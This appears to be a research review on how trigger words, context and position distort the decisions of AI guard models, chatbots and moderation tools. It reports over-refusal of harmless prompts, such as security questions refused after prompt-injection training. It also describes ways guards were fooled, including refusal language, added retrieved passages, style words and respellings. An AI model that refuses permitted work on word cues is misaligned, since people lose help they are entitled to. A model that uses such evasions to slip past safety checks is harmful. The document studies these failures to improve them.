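| ProtectAIv2 | 86.20% | 56.64% |

The first three guards also flagged most ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their errors in the last column. ProtectAIv2 gives the clearest evidence that trigger words cause errors, because it handled ordinary prompts fairly well and did much worse when trigger words appeared. However, the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, so trigger words may not explain the whole drop.

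Li and colleagues propose a stricter design with three versions of every harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word such as "override", and one with a random technical term of similar length. If only the trigger word increases refusals, inserting just any word can't explain the effect. In their summary, they report up to 50% more false refusals from a single trigger word. But the test set they describe for this experiment has 113 prompts with three trigger words each, and the ordinary prompts come from other collections, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of one word.

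Their experiment on position is more convincing. They put two harmless exam questions in each prompt and tested a Llama 3 chatbot before and after training it against prompt injection. Before the training, it refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. Afterwards, it refused 6% and 90%. Attacks in such training data often come late in the prompt, and the chatbot seems to have learned to refuse whatever comes second. Such a shortcut also produces interactions, because the same words have different effects at the beginning and end of a prompt.

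### Shortcuts that hide harm

Other shortcuts lower the score and lead a guard to miss harmful text. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that judge a chatbot's answers. In one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, even though an answer may contain both a refusal and harmful material.

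The researchers took harmful answers and compared each guard's verdicts with and without refusal language. They also ran a control with unrelated sentences. The table shows how often the additional text turned a correct flag into a miss, as a share of 282 harmful answers:

| Guard | Refusal language | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
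| GuardReasoner-8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The first three learned from the two lopsided training sets. The last two learned from data with a wider range of safe answers, including explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Refusal language affected these two hardly more than the control sentences did. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference. Four further guards, whose makers haven't published their training data, had the same weakness to varying degrees.

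In WildGuard-7B, the shortcut was a combination of words. One fragment of a refusal sentence caused errors on 4.63% of the harmful answers and the other on none, but the whole sentence caused errors on 21.35%. Testing only the fragments separately would have understated the problem, although counts of decisions can't show whether the fragments interact in the classifier's score.

Feng and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining by identifying and suppressing a small number of components inside each network that carried the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average error rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the guards that report refusals still recognized genuine refusals almost as well as before.

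### The same words with a different purpose

The most direct way to expose a shortcut is to keep the sensitive words and change the purpose of the request. Liu and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a chatbot that works through a problem before it answers. For each of 150 harmful prompts, they identified the words that most affected the model's refusal. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless prompt using the same words, such as a question about defending a computer system.

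After standard safety training, the model did not comply with 148 of the harmful prompts (98.67%), but it also failed to help fully with 142 of the harmless ones (94.67%). Those 142 include answers with unnecessary warnings as well as outright refusals. The model still solved 91.8% of a set of difficult maths problems, so it was not refusing everything.

This shows that the model hardly distinguished harmful from harmless purposes when the vocabulary stayed the same, but single words weren't necessarily responsible. Each pair could share up to fifteen tokens, or as much as half the length of the original prompt, and the model may have reacted to several of them together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of selecting words can miss features that span more than one word.

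Their training method left the first result almost unchanged, at 147 of 150, but reduced the second from 142 to 49. The same procedure supplied the harmless prompts for both training and this test, so the test probably overstates how well the method works. On three independent sets of harmless prompts, the average share that did not get a fully helpful answer still fell from 74% to 31%.

### Training on harmless twins

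The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add harmless examples containing the suspicious words to the training data. Li and Liu first trained a prompt guard, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the guard flagged pointed to a shortcut. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts with random combinations of these tokens, then retrained the guard from scratch with the new texts included.

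The retrained guard let through 87.32% of the harmless prompts with trigger words, up from 64.31%, and caught slightly more attacks than before. The same language model wrote both the test prompts and the additional training texts, which may account for some of the gain. Earlier, the share of these harmless prompts that the guard let through had dropped from 75.22% to 64.31% when the researchers added attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and spreadsheets, to the training data without matching harmless texts.

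Liu and colleagues tested how much harmless prompts built around sensitive words contribute to their method, which also includes a separate technique against shortcuts based on formatting. With the formatting technique alone, the model failed to help fully with 70% of harmless prompts, almost as many as after standard training. With the sensitive-word prompts alone, it failed to help fully with 29%.

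In another experiment, the harmless prompts used words picked at random from the harmful prompts, and this achieved about two thirds of the improvement. Choosing the influential words mattered more for safety. The model resisted 90% of harmful prompts after standard training, 86% after training with the influential words and 80% after training with random words.

HaloGuard's developers apply the idea to a whole safety policy. They give every harmful topic a harmless counterpart, which they call a benign mirror:

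1. The developers write rules for each type of harm and divide them into narrow subcategories, such as carrying out arson.
2. For each subcategory they list words that also occur in legitimate texts, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses that are easiest to confuse with the harm, such as fire investigation.
3. A language model writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together, imitating the style of a real prompt. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has a legitimate purpose, which may be legal, historical, journalistic or forensic.
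4. Automatic checks reject or rewrite twins that drift into usable instructions for causing harm. If a subcategory has no mirror, the software that assembles the data reports an error.
5. The developers apply the same changes of format to both sides, such as turning prompts into tables or role-play, so that the format doesn't give away the label.
6. Both twins go into the training set or both into the test set. Otherwise the guard could do well in the test by recognizing a topic it had already seen.

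If "accelerant" occurs in 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, the word alone provides ln(500/500) = 0 logits of evidence that a text is harmful, so the classifier has to use the rest of the prompt.

Training on these twins doesn't by itself force a classifier to learn interactions. An additive classifier could separate the twins by giving a fixed negative weight to words such as "forensic" or "statute", which would replace one shortcut with another. HaloGuard's training data makes this harder by including harmful requests that claim an educational purpose and harmless prompts that use the same framings as attacks. Fewer words then determine the label on their own, so learning how words combine helps the classifier more.

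For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated the harmful prompts to cover more languages, but not their harmless twins. The guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as suspicious and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete certainty. The developers then translated both twins into all 46 languages.

On seven public test sets, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models reached an average F1 of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard, and flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. We can't attribute this lead to the mirrors alone, because the guards also differ in their underlying language models and the rest of their training data. The largest gains were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and HaloGuard's own prompts drew some of their style from the training data that accompanies those test sets. Liu and colleagues' experiment with and without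 harmless prompts is better evidence that the approach works, although it concerns a chatbot's refusals rather than a classifier's decisions.

By design, training on twins makes the decision depend on combinations of words. In Liu and colleagues' paired test, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts with the same sensitive words grew from 4 percentage points to 65. A strong interaction may therefore be a sign of a better classifier. To find out, an auditor has to check whether the combinations that raise the score are also the harmful ones. They weren't in the case of the refusal sentences or the questions that came second. A classifier that gave "accelerant" the same high weight in every text would flag fire investigators as well as arsonists, even though its logits would show no interaction.

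## How much a word's effect changes with the prompt around it

The word "kill" may have much the same effect in most texts, even if a network can treat it differently depending on the text. To measure this variation, researchers have to put the same words into many different prompts. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight open chat models of up to 27 billion parameters. They measured how often the models themselves refused requests, rather than how separate safety classifiers behaved. The most similar type of classifier is the probe, whose input comes from the same kind of activations.

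### Every word in every prompt

Zhang and colleagues took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They appended every word to every prompt and gave the results to Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which they developed their method. For each of the 2,304 combinations of a prompt and a pair, they then calculated

D = activations with the harm word − activations with the neutral word.

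The activations come from a late layer, at the last two tokens before the model begins its answer. D is therefore a long list of numbers, one for each activation. They split it into four parts:

D = μ + A(prompt) + B(word) + I(prompt, word).

Here μ is the average of D over all prompts and pairs. A(prompt) is one prompt's average minus μ, and B(word) is one pair's average minus μ. I(prompt, word) is what remains of D after subtracting these three terms.

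An invented example with two prompts, two pairs and a single activation shows how the split works. The table gives D for each combination:

| Prompt | "bomb" instead of "garden" | "illegal" instead of "compass" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a cake recipe | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Question about fertilizer | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The overall average μ is 4. A is −2 for the cake recipe and +2 for the fertilizer question, while B is +1 for "bomb" and −1 for "illegal". For "bomb" in the fertilizer question, these parts add up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The actual value is 9, so I is 2.

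To compare the parts, square each one and add up the squares over the four combinations. This gives 64 for μ, 16 for A, 4 for B and 16 for I. The total is 100, which is also the sum of the squares of D, so the shares are 64%, 16%, 4% and 16%. In the real experiment, the shares were:

| Part of D | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (μ) | 30% | 21% |
| Prompt (A) | 32% | 33% |
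| Word (B) | 15% | 16% |
| Interaction (I) | 23% | 30% |

### How far the effects are from additive

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on μ and average out the prompt part. But their figures can also show how far the effects are from additive, which they don't discuss.

D is the effect of a word, because it compares two texts that differ only in that word. If word effects on the activations were additive, D would be the same for a given pair in every prompt. The two rows of the invented table would then be identical, and A and I would both be zero. In the real data, A and I together make up 55% of the squared size of D at the second-to-last token and 63% at the last. On this reading, more than half of a harm word's measured effect on the activations depends on the prompt.

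Calling only I the "interaction" is therefore a little misleading. In the invented table, "bomb" has an effect of 9 in the fertilizer question and 1 in the cake recipe. The difference of 8 is an interaction contrast between the word and the prompt. Half of it comes from A, because the average effect of the two harm words is larger in the fertilizer question, and half from I, because "bomb" gains more from the change of prompt than "illegal" does.

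These percentages describe activations and can't be converted into refusal rates. Some of the activations may not affect whether the model refuses. The neutral words also contribute to the percentages, since "garden" may well have a different effect in a recipe than in a question about fertilizer. Because the shares are based on squares, a few large differences can outweigh many small ones.

For 21 of the 24 pairs, the harm word's average effect on the activations pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusals. Zhang and colleagues also calculated μ from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. The harm word moved the activations in the direction of μ in 95% of these new combinations. So the prompt usually changed the size of a word's effect along μ and seldom reversed it.

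The surrounding prompt also mattered more at the end of the text than at the harm word's own token. At that token, 70% to 88% of the squared difference was specific to the word, but this difference hardly predicted refusals.

### From activations to refusals

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the change in the refusal rate varies with the shift of the activations in the direction of μ across combinations of prompt and word. They first removed from both measures whatever an average for the prompt plus an average for the word could explain, which left only the part specific to each combination. The rank correlation, ρ, between the remaining parts was 0.65. A ρ of 1 would mean that the two measures put the combinations in the same order, and a ρ of 0 that the orders are unrelated.

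When a word moved the activations further than usual for that word and that prompt, refusals also tended to rise more than usual. So the interactions in the activations show up in the model's behaviour, but we can't tell from this correlation how much of the change in refusals they account for. Refusal rates would show some interaction even without them, because adding a word can't raise the refusal rate of a prompt that the model already refuses every time.

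To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations directly. Subtracting half of μ after a harm word lowered the refusal rate by 8 percentage points, and adding half of μ after a neutral word raised it by 9. Almost all of the effect came from the last token, where A and I have their largest combined share. The experiment changed only μ, the shared part, so it doesn't show that A and I also cause refusals.

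A simpler experiment varied the position of the word. Zhang and colleagues inserted one harm word at the start, in the middle or at the end of 130 harmful prompts that the models sometimes answered. Each prompt kept the same word throughout. The table shows how much the refusal rate rose, in percentage points, for four of the eight models:

| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37 | 21 | 49 |
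| Qwen3.5-4B | 37 | 21 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 9 | 7 | 18 |

The prompt and the word are the same in all three columns, so a fixed contribution for each word can't explain the differences. A contribution that depended only on position could explain them, since the word had at least as large an effect at the end as at the other positions in all four models.

Appended words may interact with the prompt because the model reads them as part of the request. When the researchers added offensive words to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word this way. The meaning of a word like "bomb" then depends on the rest of the prompt.

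### Two rankings of the same words

A word's average effect on one set of prompts can still predict how it changes refusals on another. Zhang and colleagues appended 71,583 different words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and made a table of the average shift each word caused in the direction of μ. They then appended 40 words to 64 new prompts, half of them harmless and half harmful, which the model refused about half the time. The words' order in the table closely matched their order by effect on refusals (ρ = 0.92). On average, words from the bottom 1% of the table lowered the refusal rate by 17 percentage points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 37.

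A single number per word therefore predicted a great deal. But the researchers made a second table in the same way, using 40 everyday prompts that the model almost never refuses. The two tables agreed at only ρ = 0.32. Random error can't explain the low figure, because two tables made from separate halves of the same set of prompts agreed at 0.95 for the first set and 0.93 for the second. Some familiar harm words ended up in very different places. The table gives their percentiles, so that 99 means a larger shift than 99% of all words:

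| Word | Harmless prompts the model tends to refuse | Everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "hack" | 99 | 49 |
| "gun" | 98 | 65 |
| "meth" | 98 | 42 |
| "bomb" | 97 | 70 |
| "shoot" | 91 | 25 |

Among everyday prompts, "shoot" had a smaller effect than three quarters of the vocabulary. Other words, including "proteins" and "phytoplankton", ranked high only among these prompts, and they didn't change refusals in the test. The everyday prompts are also longer, with 90 to 170 words, while the others average 19, so subject may not be the only reason the two sets disagree.

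The most extreme words changed rank much less. The ten words that Zhang and colleagues tested from the top of the everyday table, mostly sexual terms and slurs, were all in the top 0.2% of the other table too. Adding them to everyday prompts raised the refusal rate by 37 points on average. A single number may be enough to describe the effect of such words. The effects of words about weapons, drugs and hacking depend more on the prompt, and many people write about these subjects for legitimate reasons.

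The second table's ranking of the 40 test words had a correlation of only ρ = 0.55, but this exaggerates the table's weakness because the researchers had chosen 16 of the words for the two tables' disagreement about them. On the other 24, both tables had correlations above 0.9. A third table, made from harmful prompts, reached 0.88 overall. It did better than the first table on harmful test prompts and worse on harmless ones. A table seems to work best for prompts like those used to make it.

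The correlation of 0.92 compares averages over 64 prompts, so it can be high even when words interact strongly. In the invented example above, "bomb" has an average effect of 5 and "illegal" an average of 3. A word table would correctly rank "bomb" higher, although "illegal" has the larger effect in the cake recipe. Averaging removes these differences between prompts, which matter to someone whose particular prompt was refused.

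The choice of model matters too. Zhang and colleagues made a separate table for each of the other seven models. The tables' rankings of 40 test words scored between ρ = 0.54 and 0.96, and agreement between pairs of tables ranged from 0.29 to 0.81.

### Predicting the effect in a particular prompt

Appending a word to a prompt is unnatural, so the researchers also replaced words already in the prompt. In harmless prompts that most of the models refuse, they swapped the content word with the highest value in the table for a synonym with a low value. This lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word whose value was near zero lowered it by only 1 to 5 points.

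The table was useful for choosing which word to replace, but the difference between the table values of the word and its synonym was almost unrelated to the change in refusals in a given prompt (ρ between −0.05 and 0.16). The shift that the replacement caused in that prompt's activations predicted the change much better (ρ between 0.31 and 0.80). Part of this gap may come from how the words were selected, because all the replaced words had high values and all the synonyms had low ones, which leaves less variation for the table to predict.

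Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning of the request. One language model classified 33% of the edited prompts as equivalent to the originals, and another classified 53% as equivalent. Among the edits that both models classified as equivalent, the refusal rate still fell by 5 to 20 percentage points.

### Trigger words in security texts

Training against prompt injection can make a word's effect depend on the subject of the text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tests models trained with two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless texts that contain "ignore", "override" or "bypass". The table shows how often they wrongly refused:

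| Defence | General texts | Security texts |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 70–71% | 70–71% |
| SecAlign | 3.3–6.7% | 45–65% |

The StruQ model seems to respond to the trigger words in much the same way whatever the surrounding prompt. The SecAlign model follows an instruction to override timeout settings but refuses guidance on bypassing certificate validation in a development environment. According to *The Autonomy Tax*, it has learned to react to a trigger word combined with security vocabulary rather than to the meaning of the request.

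This would be an interaction that is also a shortcut. It reduces false positives for most people but leaves them high for security staff. To calculate the interaction contrast, we would also need refusal rates for general and security texts without trigger words. If the model often refuses security texts even without trigger words, those words may add little to the refusal rate.

### Do trigger words add up in guard models?

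For separate classifiers, the evidence is thinner. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran several guard models on NotInject, Li and Liu's collection of harmless prompts with trigger words. It has 113 prompts with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The table shows how many prompts in each group the guards flagged:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
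|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are far lower than those of the prompt guards in the previous section, probably because most of these models screen for harmful content rather than prompt injection. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model. It calculates how likely the text is under each label, safe and unsafe, and picks the label with the higher likelihood.

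Granite Guardian's false positives rise sixfold between one trigger word and three. To see whether this is more than we should expect, suppose that each word independently has a 1.77% chance of causing a flag. The chance that at least one of three words does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0177)³ ≈ 5.2%.

That would be about 6 of the 113 prompts, but Granite Guardian flagged 12. For two words, the same calculation gives 3.5%, or about 4 prompts, and Granite Guardian flagged 6. The words seem to reinforce each other.

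But the difference could easily be chance, because the calculation starts from just two flagged prompts. If the true rate for one word were 3.7%, three words acting independently would produce the observed 10.6%, and a sample of 113 one-word prompts would still contain two or fewer flags about one time in five.

The three groups also contain different sentences, and those with three trigger words may be longer, stranger or more technical. A controlled test would add trigger words to the same sentences one at a time. NotInject has no group without trigger words, so we can't tell from it how often the guards would flag similar prompts without them.

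Even a real excess over 5.2% wouldn't prove that the words interact inside the score, because an additive guard, which has no interactions, can produce similar flag rates. For example, suppose an additive guard's logits for harmless prompts follow a bell curve. With one trigger word, the threshold is 2.1 standard deviations above the average, so the guard flags 1.8% of prompts. If each further trigger word raises the logit by 0.43 standard deviations, the guard flags about 5% of prompts with two words and 11% with three, which is very close to Granite Guardian's results. As the average moves towards the threshold, each additional word pushes more prompts across it than the last.

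### Different surroundings for the same text

Lek and colleagues ran a better controlled test on guards that judge a chatbot's answers. They paired each of 250 safe answers once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. The guards were supposed to judge only the answer, so their decisions should have stayed the same. With the unsafe prompts, the flag rate was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 14 for Granite Guardian and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers.

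The surrounding text affects these decisions, but it may do so without changing the effect of any word in the answer. An additive guard, which sums a separate score for each word, would also give higher scores after unsafe prompts if it counted the prompt's words as well as the answer's.

Lek and colleagues also placed harmful content at the beginning, middle or end of prompts padded with harmless filler. Several guards became much less accurate when the harmful part came early in a long text, which a fixed contribution for each word can't explain either.

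Ordinary reference material can also change decisions. Many chatbots look up related documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) imitated this by adding five Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests. They gave both versions to three Llama Guard models and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. On average, the guards changed their decision on 10.9% of the requests, and Llama Guard 4 did so on 24%.

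Nearly three quarters of these changes turned a correct flag into a miss. The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, many of which contain alarming words. About 14% of the decisions changed, and two thirds of those changes corrected a false positive. The encyclopedia text therefore tended to make both harmful and harmless requests look safer. Adding a single passage produced most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also changed decisions.

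A more recent study, *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), seems to disagree. It tested three guard models and ten general chatbots as judges of whether a request is safe. The researchers wrote 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the judges probably hadn't seen in training. One of the slang words is "bombakhalas", which describes something crazy that is about to finish. A judge that doesn't know the word might well be misled by the "bomb" in it.

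Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 6 points on average. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations did not consistently improve results, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the local terms. Giving the judges explanations that belonged to other prompts did not notably lower F1.

F1 can stay stable even when individual decisions change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed some decisions, though fewer than 30%, when they received additional context, whether relevant or not. She and colleagues counted individual changes and found that most of those on harmful requests went in the same direction. Alloula and colleagues also added much less text, supplying a few sentences, while each Wikipedia passage had at least 1,000 characters.

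The judges changed their decisions more often when a prompt contained rare words. Alloula and colleagues estimated word rarity from counts in a large collection of web text, and they suggest that judges use context mainly where their knowledge is limited. But some common words have new meanings. "Learn Chinese" has become a taunt for athletes who play badly, implying that they will have to move to a team in China. No judge changed its decision about a prompt with this phrase when given the explanation.

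If judges rely on what they learned in training, an operator's written policy may also have less influence than intended. Alloula and colleagues changed the policy so that, for example, any mention of sex was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe. On the multilingual prompts, the two revised policies should have changed more than 15% of the decisions, but the judges changed only about 5%. The judges changed more than twice as many decisions when the instructions left out the idea of safety and asked them to sort the same texts into categories "1" and "2".

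## Why testing words from a list misleads

A word-list audit tests a word in one or a few carrier texts and reports the result as a fact about the word. That report can be wrong if the word's effect depends on the rest of the text. A word may pass alone and still help to get a text flagged. The carrier text may cause the flag. The classifier may flag a word on its own but allow it in nearly every sentence people write. Some words lower the score, and a list of suspicious words will rarely include them.

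### Identity-term templates

Many word-list audits use names of social groups. An influential early list came from Jigsaw, whose classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

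They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and put such terms into templates, which gave them 77,000 test sentences. Half were harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all ___". For each term t they calculated the false positive rate FPR_t, the share of harmless sentences with that term that the classifier flagged. They then added up the distances from the overall rate:

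false positive equality difference = Σ over t of |FPR − FPR_t|.

If the overall rate is 10% and the rates for two terms are 5% and 15%, the absolute differences from the overall rate add up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A classifier that treats all terms alike scores 0.

Every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference in results between two terms must come from the terms themselves. But the results apply only to those sentences. Dixon and colleagues called their focus on identity terms a first step. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later used real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to groups.

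### Words that pass the test

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five moderation systems on these templates and on many real texts. For each group, it divided the false positive rate for texts about that group by the rate for the whole collection. A ratio of 2 means the system wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general.

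On the templates, the ratio for OpenAI's moderation service was 0 for men, women, Christians, white people, non-white people and people with disabilities. It was 0.1 for non-Christian religions, 1.83 for "straight" and its synonyms, and 3.59 for LGBT terms. An auditor with only these results would conclude that the service has a problem with terms for sexual orientation and little else.

The real texts gave different results. In a pool of mostly online comments, the ratio for non-Christian religions was 2.19. In a collection of mostly film and television plots, the ratio for men was 5.05, which means that the service flagged roughly 15% of the harmless texts about them. Proebsting and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained its model on similar templates. That training may have taught the model to handle short phrases with identity terms without much changing how it handles longer texts.

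The plots don't prove that the word "man" raises the score, because stories about men may contain more shootings. When the researchers read 50 of the texts from this collection that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, they found violence in 29. Researchers can use the templates to study terms in short phrases and the plots to study texts on a subject. To find out whether "man" and "gun" interact, someone would have to vary both words in the same plot.

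In their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues replaced minority terms in sentences with their majority counterparts, for example a term for Latino people with "white". Google's service had wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims that they expected replacing the word "Muslim" to have a large effect, but it didn't have one. They suspect that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", caused the flags. An audit that tested only the 34 terms on their list would have missed the problem.

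### Effects of the carrier text

When a carrier text already scores close to the threshold, adding a term with only a small effect can get it flagged. Suppose a classifier flags texts with a logit above 0. It gives "Tell me about ___" a logit of −4 and "How do I get rid of ___?" a logit of −0.5. A term that adds 1 brings the first text to −3 and the second to 0.5, so the classifier flags only the second. The word "weeds" might add 0.6, which would also get the second text flagged. An auditor who tests only suspicious terms in this carrier will report all of them as trigger words, but testing a few neutral words would reveal the mistake.

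Hateful carrier sentences can have the opposite effect and hide a word's influence. Hartmann and colleagues found that terms for Muslims and Jews considerably raised the scores Amazon's service gave to harmless sentences, but the difference disappeared in hateful ones. They attribute such patterns to the score's upper limit, since a sentence that already scores 0.98 can't rise much further. Half of Dixon and colleagues' templates are toxic, so an average over all of them would understate the bias in harmless sentences.

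Hartmann and colleagues' method also assumes that the replaced term has no special interaction with the rest of the sentence. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real posts. The assumption is plausible for the templates because they are simple. The average effects varied more between groups in the real posts. The researchers attribute this to the terms interacting with the richer context, but the smaller number of real posts could also explain some of it.

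Real posts can be unrepresentative too. These came from HateXplain, a hate speech research dataset in which 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms are labeled hateful. An average over those sentences mainly describes the terms' effect in hateful posts.

### Words in ordinary use

If a classifier flags "kill" alone but allows "kill the process", that flag affects almost nobody, because people rarely send the word by itself.

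To judge how much a trigger word matters, the auditor needs harmless texts in which people really use it, and there are plenty of them. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, searched three collections of social media posts for 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. They compared the matches with labels that people had given the posts:

| Collection | Abusive posts without a listed word | Posts with a listed word that are neither abusive nor offensive |
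|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) | 583 of 2,054 (28%) |
| Davidson | 22 of 1,430 (2%) | 3,992 of 24,563 (16%) |
| Founta | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) | 5,517 of 31,945 (17%) |

The posts in the last column test for false positives much better than the words alone. The other column shows how much abuse a list of slurs and swear words misses. The Davidson collection looks like an exception only because its makers found the posts by searching Twitter for slurs from one of the same lists.

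### Words that lower the score

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method for dividing a score among words, to find which words had lowered the scores of hateful texts that the commercial services failed to flag. "Lucky" was among the five words with the strongest lowering effect for OpenAI, Google and Perspective, and "brave" was among the top five for Amazon. Two of the researchers also read a sample of the missed texts and attributed between 4% and 9% of the misses, depending on the service, to positive words.

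Nobody would put "lucky" on a list of suspicious words, and a test that shows only decisions would miss its effect anyway. The classifier flags neither the word alone nor a harmless carrier text that contains it. A word that lowers the classifier's score can change the decision only in a text that would otherwise be flagged, so an auditor looking for such words needs carriers on both sides of the threshold.

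It is also hard to guess which words to try. Zhang and colleagues picked six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to make a chat model refuse less often, including words that suggested fiction, education or official permission. None of the groups worked reliably. When they scanned the whole vocabulary instead, the words linked to the least refusal described a style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical". Ten of these words lowered the refusal rate by 30 percentage points on harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, and by 19 points on harmful ones. The model answered in the style the word named.

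The researchers' list of 99 harm words, compiled from two well-known classifications of harmful requests, had the same problem. It included none of the ten words in the whole vocabulary that had the strongest effect on everyday prompts.

### The number of combinations

The obvious remedy is to test words together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A list of n words contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 200 words, that makes 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. The table gives the time for testing each combination in five carrier texts, at the speed limits that Hartmann and colleagues list for Perspective and OpenAI:

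| Words tested together | Combinations | Queries | Perspective (1 per second) | OpenAI (25 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Two | 19,900 | 99,500 | 28 hours | 66 minutes |
| Three | 1,313,400 | 6,567,000 | 76 days | 3 days |

Testing pairs is therefore manageable, but testing triples would take more queries than the five million Hartmann and colleagues needed for their whole audit. At the price they list for Microsoft's service, $0.40 per 1,000 queries, the triples would cost about $2,600. These figures ignore word order. Counting each order separately would double the number of pairs and multiply the number of triples by six.

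Testing a longer list this way soon becomes impractical. The 71,583 words that Zhang and colleagues scanned form about 2.6 billion pairs, which would take more than three years to test in a single carrier text at 25 queries per second.

An auditor can test a random sample of the triples, but this gives a weak guarantee. Suppose the classifier flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen triples. If it flagged 0.1% of all triples, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the classifier flags fewer than 0.1% of triples. For a list of 200 words, that could still be about 1,300 flagged triples. Some censors deliberately target such combinations. On the Chinese messaging app WeChat, for example, filters have blocked messages only when several keywords appeared together.

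Most random triples of words would never occur in a real message, so the auditor can save many queries by testing only words that people use together. A collection of real texts provides these combinations, along with the grammar that connects them.

### When one word decides

A word list predicts some systems' decisions quite well. Twitch, a live video platform, offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back unwanted chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues created channels only they could see and had chatbots post more than 107,000 comments from four research collections. With every discrimination filter at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments and flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

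The researchers then selected 110 hateful, slur-free comments that AutoMod had let through. When they replaced the name of the group in each comment with a slur for that group, AutoMod flagged all 110. They didn't put the same slurs into harmless comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest of each hateful comment contributed to the decision.

Another of their experiments suggests that the rest of the sentence matters little. They had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, such as ones meant to teach or encourage, using 20 sensitive expressions that aren't slurs. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules explicitly allow some sensitive words when the intent is clearly to empower. If a tool flags an expression almost regardless of context, a list of the expressions it flags describes its behavior well.

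Even here, each entry on the list needs several variants, because changes in spelling reduced the share of 50 sensitive expressions that AutoMod caught from 100% to as little as 4%. Some messages also vanished before they reached AutoMod. The researchers suspect a separate blocklist, which accounted for 55% of the hateful comments about sex, sexuality and gender. A tester who only checks whether a message appears in the chat will confuse the two systems.

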